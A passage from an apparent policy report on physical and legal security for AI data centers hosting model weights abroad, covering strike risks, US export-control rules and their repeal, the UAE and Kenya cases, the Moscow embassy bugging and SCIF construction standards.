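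Air defenses also create an insider risk. Emirati soldiers would presumably operate the interceptors and jammers, so the host state would have armed people permanently at or near the campus. The developer could not vet them or order them to leave, even if the UAE and the United States fell out.

### Access during evacuation and repair

A military strike weakens access control for much longer than an ordinary fire does. Guards may have to leave because of the danger of another attack, and repair crews then come and go for months. AWS said its work in Bahrain involved repairing the building, cooling and power, coordinating with local authorities, and checking that its staff would be safe. Many of the specialists needed for such repairs would be new to the site, and managers under pressure to restore service have a reason to rush background checks.

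Pingoru's copy of AWS's Bahrain log contains no mention of theft or intrusion. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the log is meant to tell customers which services work, and a company that found a drive missing from a damaged building would have little reason to announce it there. According to The Stack, Amazon declined to answer questions beyond its status updates.

The rush to rescue data also makes theft easier to hide. AWS sensibly urged customers to copy their data to other regions right away, but when thousands of customers do this at once, a large transfer that would normally look suspicious is easy to miss. An AI developer can avoid this problem by storing an encrypted copy of its weights at another secure site before a war starts. It then has no need to send the weights out during an evacuation, and its staff can treat any large outgoing transfer as a possible theft.

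The operator also has to account for the drives in the damaged halls. Data that AWS can't restore access to may still exist on drives that survived, even if the building has no power or working servers. Unless the operator encrypted the drives and kept the keys elsewhere, someone should guard the rubble until every drive has been found or destroyed.

### Should data centers be far from cities?

The best-known case for remote sites is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state seemed close to dominating others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, first by spying and hacking and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy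 with nuclear deterrence. They want data centers built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer civilians, an idea that comes from Cold War thinking about sparing cities in a nuclear war.

The law of war partly supports them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas as far as feasible, and a data center that does military work may be such an objective. CEOBS adds that data centers are often in populated areas, where smoke and other pollution from an attack could harm people in the surrounding area.

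However, much of the civilian harm in the Gulf and Russia came from lost services, and moving the servers into a desert would not have kept the payment systems running. The argument for remote sites is therefore stronger for a campus that only trains models than for one that serves banks and hospitals. Remote campuses also have people on them, especially during construction, when there can be thousands of workers on site.

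A more serious objection is that sparing civilians could make an attack more tempting. Suppose a remote location cuts the deaths from each strike by 90% but makes strikes five times as likely. Expected deaths fall by half, but the expected number of destroyed campuses is five times as high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would see this as partly an advantage, because their form of deterrence works only if rivals believe an attack is possible. A developer that has just spent $30 billion on a campus will not. There is no good evidence on how much civilian deaths deter such strikes, and Iran was attacking residential areas anyway.

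Stargate UAE is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, but it may lose much of the benefit of being outside the city because it is near an air base that Iran was already attacking. Dispersing data centers could also reduce that benefit in a country as small as the UAE, because it will be hard to keep many sites away from people. The new 100-megawatt data center, for example, is being built in Ajman, which is the smallest of the seven emirates and mostly urban.

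## US conditions on AI chips and model weights held abroad

The government whose soldiers would defend an Abu Dhabi data center campus against drones could also order those soldiers to enter it. The host state also writes the laws that apply there, licenses the guards, and controls the border that every technician and spare part must cross. Since 2024 the United States has tried to set security terms for foreign sites, mainly by attaching conditions to AI chip exports. Its most detailed terms never took effect, and it formally repealed them in November 2026.

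### What a host state can do inside a campus

Most governments can send in fire, building, customs and labor inspectors. They can order a company to hand over data, seize its equipment as evidence, require it to hire local staff or licensed local guards, cut off its power, and revoke its engineers' visas. In extreme cases, they can take over the company.

Wealthy democracies use such powers too. In 2024 the US Congress widened a surveillance law to cover companies that merely have access to equipment carrying communications. These companies may include a data center's landlord. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order allowing it to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, but suspended the order in November.

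A government usually makes a lawful demand by sending the company a document. The developer can contest it in court, ask the US government for help, or close the site. It can also keep the encryption keys abroad and require two people at headquarters to release them, so that nobody in the country is able to comply. A threat to jail the local manager would then endanger the manager without producing the model weights. Secrecy rules complicate this defense. British law, for example, forbids a company to reveal that it has received certain orders to make data accessible, and a similar rule elsewhere could stop a local manager from telling headquarters about a demand.

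Covert access gives the developer no such chance to respond. An intelligence service can recruit a technician, tamper with a server while it sits in customs, or send an officer in with the fire inspectors. It can also hire foreigners. In 2021, three former members of the US military or intelligence agencies agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over helping an Emirati company hack for the UAE's government. Holding the decryption keys abroad is less useful against covert access, because chips have to work with decrypted weights to answer a user's request. The operator has to rely on the measures it uses against any other insider, such as the two-person rule and limits on outgoing data.

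### The 2024 program for approved data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China in 2022 and to the Gulf and other places in 2023. In October 2024 it began allowing companies that passed a review to become "validated end users," whose foreign data centers could receive chips without a license for each shipment.

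Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, applicants were asked to describe their physical security, staff vetting, network, suppliers and customers. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would judge each application and consider whether the host state had given the United States assurances about the technology's safe use. Approved companies had to allow visits by US officials and report twice a year on their chips, their customers and what the customers used the chips for.

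BIS would write the conditions into each approval letter, and the rule itself set no minimum number of guards or maximum response time. BIS could therefore require more in a riskier country, but outsiders would not know what it had required. It expected only about ten applications.

BIS said it would publish the name and location of each approved data center in its regulations. The list would hardly help a state with satellites, but it could make a site easier for a thief or saboteur to find. The next version of the program let companies list a corporate address instead.

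### The security terms of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (BIS, 2025). The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for the United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It also created the first US export control on model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted models no more capable than the best ones already published.

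Companies could again apply for approved status, but now had to meet a common list of requirements. The main ones for security were these.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Guards | A roving patrol around the clock, or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response |
| Building | No windows in the server areas, and compliance with parts of a Defense Department standard for secure rooms |
| Tampering and seizure | Means of detecting and defeating tampering, and procedures to prevent seizure of the chips |
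| Staff | A vetting plan for everyone with access, and an insider threat program |
| Unescorted access | Nobody on US sanctions lists, and nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of China or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Storage of weights | Dedicated devices that no other organization used |
| Outgoing data | A monitored limit on every interface that could expose the weights |
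| Location of weights | The United States or a close partner, or a site elsewhere that a company based in one of them owned or operated |
| Training | No training of a covered model outside those countries without permission |
| Checks | A yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor, a count of the chips twice a year, and audits by BIS |

The guard requirement was weaker than it looked because it set a time for guards to respond but no time for barriers to delay an intruder. With the sensors and ten-minute barriers of the earlier example, guards who take 15 minutes to arrive have only about a 15% chance of interrupting an intruder. Restoring the 80% chance would require barriers that hold for half an hour. A site could also choose the patrol instead of the alarms, and the wording did not bar it from relying on the host state's police.

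The limit on outgoing data was much stricter. If an interface allowed enough output to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. Sending one terabyte in six months takes about half a megabit a second. The earlier example's limit of 10 megabits a second is 20 times as fast and would have triggered the restriction.

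The rule targeted China far more than the host state. The bar on unescorted access covered people who had worked for Chinese intelligence but not those who had worked for the host's intelligence service. Another paragraph barred approved companies and their staff, in their professional roles, from ties to military and intelligence organizations. That might have excluded a company with close links to the host's security services, but a technician whom those services had secretly recruited would not declare the tie.

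The requirement to prevent seizure is hard to meet because private guards cannot lawfully resist police who arrive with a court order. The operator can protect the model by erasing the keys and the weights, but this does not stop anyone from taking the chips. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, said in 2025 that they had no kill switch, so the developer could not count on disabling them remotely.

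The rule's most reliable protection may have been its limit on how much computing power could go abroad. An approved American company could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close partners. The company would have needed more than 14 gigawatts in total to fill Stargate UAE's first gigawatt by itself, assuming it used similar chips everywhere. A locally based company such as G42 could have received the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one country by 2027. If a host state had seized everything within its borders, the developers would still have had most of their computing power elsewhere. These limits don't protect model weights, because stealing a single copy is enough to obtain the model.

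### Repeal, and the rule of November 2026

BIS had given companies a year, until January 2026, to meet the main security requirements, but they never had to comply. In May 2025, two days before most of the other provisions were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

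The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, removed the worldwide license requirement and noted that the government had never enforced it. The rule also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer storing its weights abroad no longer faces an export control written specifically for weights, though a license for the chips could still include conditions on what they run.

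The new rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. Now anyone who exports advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centers that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

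The rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

That exemption makes sense for keeping chips from Chinese buyers, since an American company has more to fear from US prosecutors than a foreign one does. It matters less for the building's security, because an American operator in Malaysia still depends on Malaysian police and its technicians are subject to Malaysian law.

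The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. Neither bill would require physical barriers, guards or staff background checks at data centers abroad.

### What is known about the UAE's terms

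The UAE became the main test of these policies through a private deal. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the company now leading the Abu Dhabi campus, and took a seat on its board. The companies said they had signed a binding assurance agreement, the first of its kind, which the US and UAE governments had helped develop. The companies did not publish the agreement.

Reuters reported some of the terms the next month from an interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. Damages could compensate Microsoft, but they could not make a government give back copied model weights. Smith also said that a later phase could involve transferring model weights, and Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data center with tighter access control. G42 had separately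 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, according to press reports.

The two governments announced their own framework alongside the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, which the U.S. Department of Commerce called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against the diversion of US technology. The table separates what the parties have stated from what is only reported or remains unknown.

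| Question | Stated publicly | Only reported, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Stargate UAE? | G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it | Who employs the technicians, and who guards the site |
| How many chips may G42 buy? | The equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, under an approval in November 2025 | No limit since July 2026, on a condition about its nationality |
| Are frontier weights in the country? | Microsoft said in November 2025 that it used chips there to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Which models, and any limits in the licenses |
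| Who may inspect? | The November 2025 approval came with security and reporting requirements | The text of those requirements, and whether US officials can visit unannounced |
| What if someone breaks the terms? | Microsoft can seek damages from G42 | Any penalty in the agreement between the governments |

Microsoft's statement very probably means that weights of advanced models are already in the UAE. A data center can forward requests to another country, but chips in the UAE can process them only if the weights are in the chips' memory. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services from the campus to other countries, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That plan also requires capable models on the site, though not necessarily the developer's newest.

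*UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese) reports that the US upgraded the UAE's status under its export controls in July 2026. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that G42 can now buy the most advanced processors without limit but must become American within nine months, which would be by about April 2027.

Moving G42's headquarters to the United States would give American courts and regulators more power over the company. It would change less in Abu Dhabi, where the buildings, the staff's families and the police would remain. Unless the condition also changed who controls the company, the UAE's national security adviser would still have authority over it.

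The United States granted the upgrade in recognition of the UAE's support for American national security interests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. That support may be a sound reason to trust an ally, but it doesn't show that the data centers are secure. The threat of punishment is also less believable, because a US government that needs Emirati military help may prefer to overlook a suspected theft.

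### Kenya, a host with fewer resources

Microsoft and G42 also planned a campus in Kenya, whose government has far less money than the UAE's. In May 2024 they announced a $1 billion package that included a data center at Olkaria, a geothermal field in the Rift Valley about 60 miles from Nairobi. It would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. G42 and its partners would build it, and Microsoft would run cloud services from it within two years of signing final agreements. The data center does not seem to have opened, so it is best treated as a plan.

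Power supply is a difficulty. A 1-gigawatt campus would use the equivalent of more than 40% of Kenya's peak demand, which is about 2.4 gigawatts. When the companies made their announcement, Kenya's geothermal plants together produced slightly less than a gigawatt. The country also had several nationwide blackouts in 2023 and 2024. A campus beside the geothermal wells could avoid some of the grid's failures, but it would depend on a few plants and short lines, much like a rural American site with one substation.

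Kenya has a working data regulator, a commissioner created by the Data Protection Act of 2019 who can investigate companies. The act also lets the government require that certain data stay on servers in Kenya, but it is meant to protect personal information and barely covers model weights. The commissioner's largest fine is 5 million shillings (about $39,000), which would not deter the owner of a $1 billion campus.

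The police have more forceful powers and can quickly seize a foreign technology company's equipment. In August 2023 they raided a Nairobi warehouse of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took machines that they believed held data from scans of Kenyans' eyes. The government had grounds for concern, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the data. If those machines had been servers holding unencrypted weights, the police would have taken the weights too, perhaps without knowing it.

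Lawful compulsion and covert access also overlap in Kenyan law. The National Intelligence Service Act of 2012 lets officers with a High Court warrant secretly enter a place, copy material and install equipment. The company would not learn of a warrant in time to challenge it. Many richer countries have similar laws.

A police unit that protects critical infrastructure could probably guard the campus. The militant group al-Shabaab has repeatedly destroyed phone masts near the Somali border, but Olkaria is hundreds of miles away. Foreign spies are a more likely threat to the weights. Reuters reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries, though China denied it. A government that has trouble protecting its own networks can give a campus little warning of an attack on the developer's networks.

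The UAE could probably keep most foreign spies away from the Abu Dhabi campus, but it has the money and skill to use a stolen model itself. As a host, Kenya would have less use for the weights but would find it harder to stop others from stealing them.

US export rules don't reflect this difference. Kenya is not in the country groups for which the November 2026 rule restores license requirements, nor is it one of the five additions. Chips for an ordinary commercial data center there therefore generally need no license, so BIS has no application to which it could attach security terms. The January 2025 rule would have required a license, and its repeal removed US leverage in the countries where a developer can expect the least help from the state.

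### Would a host keep its promises?

Supporters of building in the Gulf argue that the UAE has too much to lose by breaking US conditions. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a host that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying them. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also argued in 2025 that refusing to sell would push such countries toward Chinese suppliers, and that Washington would have no influence over those suppliers' data centers.

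A rough calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a host gains V by secretly copying a model and loses F in future business if anyone finds out, which happens with probability p. Copying pays only if

V > p × F.

If a copied model is worth $1 billion to the host, and getting caught would lose it $30 billion in business, the cost of Stargate UAE, then the host should expect a net loss from copying whenever the chance of detection is above 3.3%. A host whose only project is worth $1 billion could expect a net gain from copying the same model unless detection were certain. Large investments can therefore make a host more trustworthy, while a small project in a poor country gives the United States much less leverage. The model's value to the host is hard to estimate, though, and a government that thinks a model is vital to its defense may value it at far more than $1 billion.

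The value of future business, F, can also collapse if the host expects Washington to cut off its chips anyway, because of a quarrel or a new president. The host then has little left to protect and a strong reason to copy what it can before the cutoff. Frequent changes in US policy make this worse. In less than two years, the UAE went from facing a cap on its chips to reportedly facing no cap. A host whose status has changed so much for political reasons may doubt that good behavior will preserve it.

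Critics reply that no contract can control hardware on another state's territory. A recent case in Armenia, where an AI campus has been announced, supports their view. In July 2025, after the arrest of the owner of the country's private electricity network, the government put a state-appointed manager in charge of it. An emergency arbitrator in Stockholm told Armenia not to proceed, but the manager stayed in place. Arbitration in London would likewise not stop Emirati soldiers from entering a data center.

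Arbitration would work better afterward. Most countries, including the UAE, have signed a treaty that lets the winner collect an award from the loser's property abroad, and G42 and its investors own a lot of property abroad. The risk of losing it would deter them from openly seizing a campus. It would deter covert copying much less, because Microsoft would first have to prove that someone copied the weights and that G42 was responsible.

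### What evidence of compliance exists

The public evidence comes almost entirely from the companies and governments involved. Microsoft has said it did substantial work to meet the security conditions of its UAE licenses, and the US government's decision to approve more chips suggests it was satisfied. Neither has published an inspection report. There is no public finding of a violation at the UAE sites, but the terms are secret, so outsiders could hardly recognize one.

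Inspectors can at least check where the chips are. Sacks pointed out that the racks are enormous and that someone can simply go and count them. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators are missing, an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen positions has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, provided that nobody has filled the gaps with fakes. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, but they could carry out checks of that size.

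Checking who uses the chips is harder. Mattone reports that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to China. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this by requiring data centers to investigate who owns their customers. An auditor can compare customer lists with usage records, but a Chinese company can conceal its involvement by using a front company in a third country.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft. The best available evidence that nobody has copied them would be indirect, such as complete logs of outgoing data stored outside the host state's reach, surprise tests of the guards, and proof that nobody in the country could release the keys. The yearly certificate in the January 2025 rule would have covered some of these checks. Since the repeal, a developer has to demand such checks in its own contract before it sends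 its weights into the country.

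## The Moscow embassy and the US rules for secure rooms abroad

A developer can write inspections into its contract with a host state, but inspectors who arrive after construction cannot easily see what the builders put inside the walls. In Moscow, Soviet workers hid so many listening devices in a new American embassy that its main office building stood unused for years. Current US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence specify who may build them and who must watch the builders.

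### Listening devices in the concrete

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1969 and 1972 to let each other build new embassies, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. In Moscow, Soviet crews built the structure with Soviet materials. They also installed other systems under American supervision, and only the interior of the top four floors was reserved for American workers, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The Americans laid the office building's cornerstone in September 1979. Soviet crews cast many of the concrete parts off-site, with no Americans watching.

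Robert Lamb, head of the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security, told Congress in 1987 that the US government had known from the start that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, would try to plant devices. But officials thought they could fix the problem after taking over the building. One of them conceded in a 1987 Newsweek article, reposted by the Advanced Electronic Security Company, that this "may have been too optimistic". A diplomat interviewed for ADST, an oral history project, recalled a general feeling that Americans would be safe because they were building the sensitive rooms themselves.

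The State Department stopped work on the embassy in August 1985, after nearly six years. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz said the walls and columns contained "a honeycomb of listening devices". Time's *Fallout from the Scandal* reports that investigators had trouble finding the devices, and that they drilled into one wall to reach a suspicious object that turned out to be an empty beer can. They did find reinforcing rods in five pillars that were apparently designed to work as antennas.

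The Soviets were more careful with their own new embassy in Washington, where they had found American listening devices in the apartment buildings. An architect of the complex, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), said they X-rayed every inch of the main building's steel the night before it went up. They also refused concrete parts made off site and spent three months scanning the outside of the finished consulate. This was slow, but it let them check most parts while they could still reject them.

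### Fifteen years and a partial rebuild

The State Department had estimated that the whole Moscow complex would cost $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). By March 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million, and the department had spent about $137 million. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) attributes the overrun to inflation, added requirements, security changes and Soviet delays, so the listening devices explain only part of the overrun.

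Repairing the damage was more expensive. In December 1990 the State Department estimated that demolishing and rebuilding the office building alone would cost $270 million, mostly for security, and GAO's *Reconstruction of U.S. Embassy, Moscow* warned that this could be too low. The following March a department official proposed a cheaper plan he called the "top hat", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). American workers would remove the top floor of the eight-story building and add three secure floors with American materials. The government eventually adopted a version of this plan, and diplomats moved into the building in 2000, 15 years after construction had stopped.

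In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans for the devices and a case of samples, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). The United States rebuilt the top of the building anyway, presumably because it could not be sure the plans were complete.

### How quickly someone must answer the alarm

The current rules are called ICD 705, after the directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2010. They apply to sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, the rooms where the US government and its contractors handle their most closely held intelligence. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the main requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical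 Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the details. The draft SL5 standard for AI borrows from these rules.

The time limit for answering an alarm depends on whether staff lock everything in approved safes when they are not using it (closed storage) or may leave it out (open storage).

| Room | Longest permitted response time |
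|---|---|
| In the US, closed storage | 15 minutes |
| In the US, open storage with security in depth | 15 minutes |
| In the US, open storage without it | 5 minutes |
| Abroad, closed storage | 15 minutes |
| Abroad, open storage | 5 minutes |

US rules require security in depth for secure rooms abroad. A compound with its own American response force meets the requirement, but so does a fence with a controlled gate, which nearly every AI campus has.

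The rules discourage open storage abroad. In countries with a high risk of technical spying, the head of the intelligence agency concerned must approve each case. The rules also generally limit open storage to buildings where Americans with security clearances are present around the clock.

An AI rack in use resembles open storage, because the chips need decrypted weights in their memory and nobody can lock those in a safe between requests. Encrypted drives on a shelf are closer to closed storage. The five-minute limit therefore suits a campus better than the 15-minute one, even in the United States, where a fence might formally qualify the campus for the longer limit.

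The interruption formula supports the stricter limit. The walls of most overseas SCIFs must withstand forced entry for five minutes. If the detection and communication rates are the same as in the earlier example, and the alarm goes off when the intruder reaches the wall, responders who take five minutes have a 43% chance of interrupting the intruder. If they take 15 minutes, the chance is under 2%. In a closed-storage room, opening a safe would delay the intruder further, but a running AI rack is not kept in a safe.

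Sensors at the fence can make up the difference. A quarter-mile walk from the fence to the wall adds about five minutes and raises the chance to 80%. The 224 acres of an average data center are enough for this if the building is in the middle. But a deputy 20 minutes away meets neither time limit, so a remote campus would need its own guards.

### What the threat categories measure

The construction rules for secure rooms abroad depend on the State Department's threat list, which rates the threat of hidden microphones and similar technical spying in different places. Category I covers especially vulnerable buildings in places with a high or critical threat, Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the threat is high, and Category III covers places with a low or medium threat. If a city isn't on the list, builders use the rating of the nearest listed city in the same country.

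A safe, well-policed capital can be in Category I if its intelligence service is good at planting devices, because these ratings do not measure crime or how quickly the police arrive. The threat list is classified, and documents that link a rating to a particular site normally are too, so a private developer would need the government's help to find out which rules to copy.

### Who may build the room

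The table shows the main construction rules for SCIFs abroad that are not under an ambassador's authority, such as those on military bases.

| Subject | Category III | Categories I and II |
|---|---|---|
| General construction | US citizens and US firms | US citizens and US firms |
| Finishing work, such as closing up walls and painting | Americans with a Secret clearance | Americans with a Top Secret clearance |
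| When surveillance of uncleared workers begins | When work starts on the room or its main utilities | Also when work starts on neighboring public or office areas |
| Share of materials that staff may pick at random from general building stock | Up to 35% | Up to 25% |
| Search of a new room for hidden devices | If the official who approves the room requires it | Required in Category I, optional in II |

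Construction surveillance technicians with Top Secret clearances watch the uncleared workers. The technicians are trained in surveillance and the building trades, so they can recognize when someone is installing a pipe in an odd way. Cleared American guards check workers, vehicles and equipment at the entrances. Local guards may search people and toolboxes under American supervision.

The specification bans workers from countries where the technical threat is critical and from those on a State Department list of prohibited countries. The nationality rule for other workers has exceptions. On a military base, the approving official may let foreign citizens or firms do general construction, with precautions, and may replace the surveillance technicians with other measures. Uncleared workers may install the main utility lines while technicians watch. A project whose workers all have Top Secret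 clearances needs no technicians. The 2010 standard only requires American firms and citizens "to the greatest extent practical", and agencies can waive requirements in exceptional circumstances.

Rooms in embassies must also comply with separate diplomatic security standards, and the stricter rule applies wherever the two differ. In December 1987, the same year as the hearings on the Moscow embassy, Congress passed a law that requires the State Department to certify the security arrangements for such a project before construction starts.

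The rules are looser inside the United States. Builders should be American companies that use citizens, but they may also employ permanent residents. The approving official can accept other foreigners if the project takes precautions. The rules require surveillance technicians only abroad. If the same rules applied to AI data centers, a campus in rural Texas would be much easier to build than one in Abu Dhabi.

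The purchasing rules are strict but cheap to copy. If staff abroad can't inspect a material, they should normally have it shipped under guard or in a container that shows tampering. If the escort loses sight of the shipment, nobody may use it in the room. When staff do buy such materials locally, they choose a supplier at random, give no notice and don't say what the material is for. The specification also warns against buying repeatedly from the same suppliers, because a hostile intelligence service could notice the pattern.

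### Revisions since 2020

These rules were still in force in mid-2026, but a replacement was forthcoming. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), version 1.5.1, added a chapter on allied officers who work in American SCIFs. Its list of changes doesn't include any changes to the response times or building rules.

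In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Many older rooms had been operating under earlier rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told defense contractors that they had until the end of 2025 to submit plans for meeting new standards, including stricter ones for entry controls and cameras.

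The government withdrew the requirement for those plans on May 4, 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property consultancy says that version 1.5.1 remains in effect, that a revised version is coming and that existing rooms may have to meet it. A developer that copies the current rules should therefore leave room for more shielding against radio signals, which is much more expensive to add later, according to the 2010 standard.

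### Thousands of workers and a short schedule

An AI campus is a far bigger construction project than a SCIF. Up to 6,500 people may work on the Shackelford County site at once. The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus were complete about 19 months after the announcement. Cushman & Wakefield estimate that even one secure room usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and get approved. An industry representative quoted in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) said approval alone was taking 12 to 18 months.

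The next table compares applying the rules to a whole campus with applying them to one core room. It assumes that the campus covers 2 million square feet and has ten guard posts, and that the core room covers 10,000 square feet and has one post. Both cases assume five guards per post to cover all shifts and one surveillance technician for every ten workers. The costs use the range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot in Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*.

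| | Whole campus | Core room |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, all US citizens | 6,500 | 40 |
| Surveillance technicians | 650 | 4 |
| Guards | 50 | 5 |
| Construction at SCIF prices | $700 million to $2 billion | $3.5 million to $10 million |

Cost would not rule out the first column. Even $2 billion is less than 7% of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE costs, although SCIF prices are mostly for offices and a server hall would cost more. Finding 6,500 American builders willing to move abroad would be harder, since campuses in the US need the same electricians and pipefitters. The host state could also refuse them visas or insist on local hires.

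A private developer in the United States may not be allowed to hire only citizens. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents, refugees and some others because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

Clearances are scarce too. If a third of Shackelford's builders did finishing work, about 2,200 people would need one. The minutes report a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret clearance cases in March 2026. A company can't obtain clearances on its own, because the government has to sponsor them for classified work. Clearances might not exclude many people, since the government approves 98% of applications and renewals. At that rate, it would refuse 44 of the 2,200 workers. The process may still discourage people with something to hide from applying.

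Guards are more practical on a large site, because the number needed depends mainly on the number of gates. Searching everyone is impractical, because at 30 seconds each, 6,500 workers would take almost five and a half hours to get through ten lanes every morning. Searching a random tenth of them would take about half an hour. A worker who smuggled something in every day would then have a 65% chance of being searched at least once in ten days, but one who did it only once would probably get through.

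A core room is the most practical part to copy. Ordinary crews could build the shell of the campus, and a small vetted crew could then build the room inside it, much as the Americans put secure floors on top of a Soviet structure. The room would hold the encryption keys, the master copy of the weights and the equipment that limits outgoing data. A developer could also build the room at home and ship it. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile secure rooms. According to the 2020 specification, prefabricated rooms may not meet the standard, even if their makers advertise that they do.

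However, a core room protects only the keys and the master copy. A running model's weights are also in the accelerators of the main halls, which ordinary crews built, so those halls still need the usual measures against insiders.

### What inspection after construction could recover

Finding one hidden device is much easier than proving that none remain. Suppose 5 of a building's 1,000 concrete parts contain a device. If inspectors X-ray 100 parts at random, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one device, and if they X-ray 500, the chance is 97%. But to be sure of finding all five, they have to examine practically every part. Investigators in Moscow had found enough to know the building was unsafe, but could not make it safe without replacing the upper floors.

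The current rules reflect this problem. When an agency abroad extends a SCIF into space it had not already kept secure, workers must strip out the new area before rebuilding it, and a search for devices follows. Such demolition is feasible for a few offices but not for a new AI campus.

An AI campus has some advantages over an embassy. A microphone that easily picks up diplomats' conversations cannot pick up model weights from a chip's memory. A hidden transmitter sending 1 megabit a second would need about 93 days to send a terabyte, which gives the operator a long time to notice the signal. The keys are a greater worry because each is only a few dozen characters long, so a device could send one in an instant. Inspectors should therefore start with the rooms where staff handle keys and the cables that leave the building.

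Server halls also tend to have bare walls and open cable trays, so inspectors can compare much of the wiring with the drawings. They can't check buried lines this way, so the specification requires someone to watch whenever a trench is filled for a new SCIF abroad. This rule would work on a large campus, because each trench is open for only a short time and one technician with a camera can record it.

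Inspecting equipment is harder. Soviet agents put listening devices in 16 typewriters at the American missions in Moscow and Leningrad. A retired security officer recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that his team came across the attack in 1978, but nobody understood it until 1984. A server has far more parts than a typewriter, and a campus has thousands of servers, so guarding shipments from the factory onward will probably protect the operator better than examining servers after they arrive. If a server is suspect, though, the operator can replace it in an afternoon, much faster than it could replace a concrete column.

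Inspection also can't stop builders from passing on what they learned. Thousands of people will leave the site knowing where the cameras, cable routes and emergency exits are, and some may later need money. The specification requires security managers abroad to record any worker who leaves the project under unusual circumstances, so that officials can check for a connection to foreign intelligence. An AI campus could do the same at little cost. It could also change every lock and alarm code when the builders leave, so that nobody can get in with an old code, as the Advania burglars apparently did.

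## The draft Security Level 5 standard on a remote site

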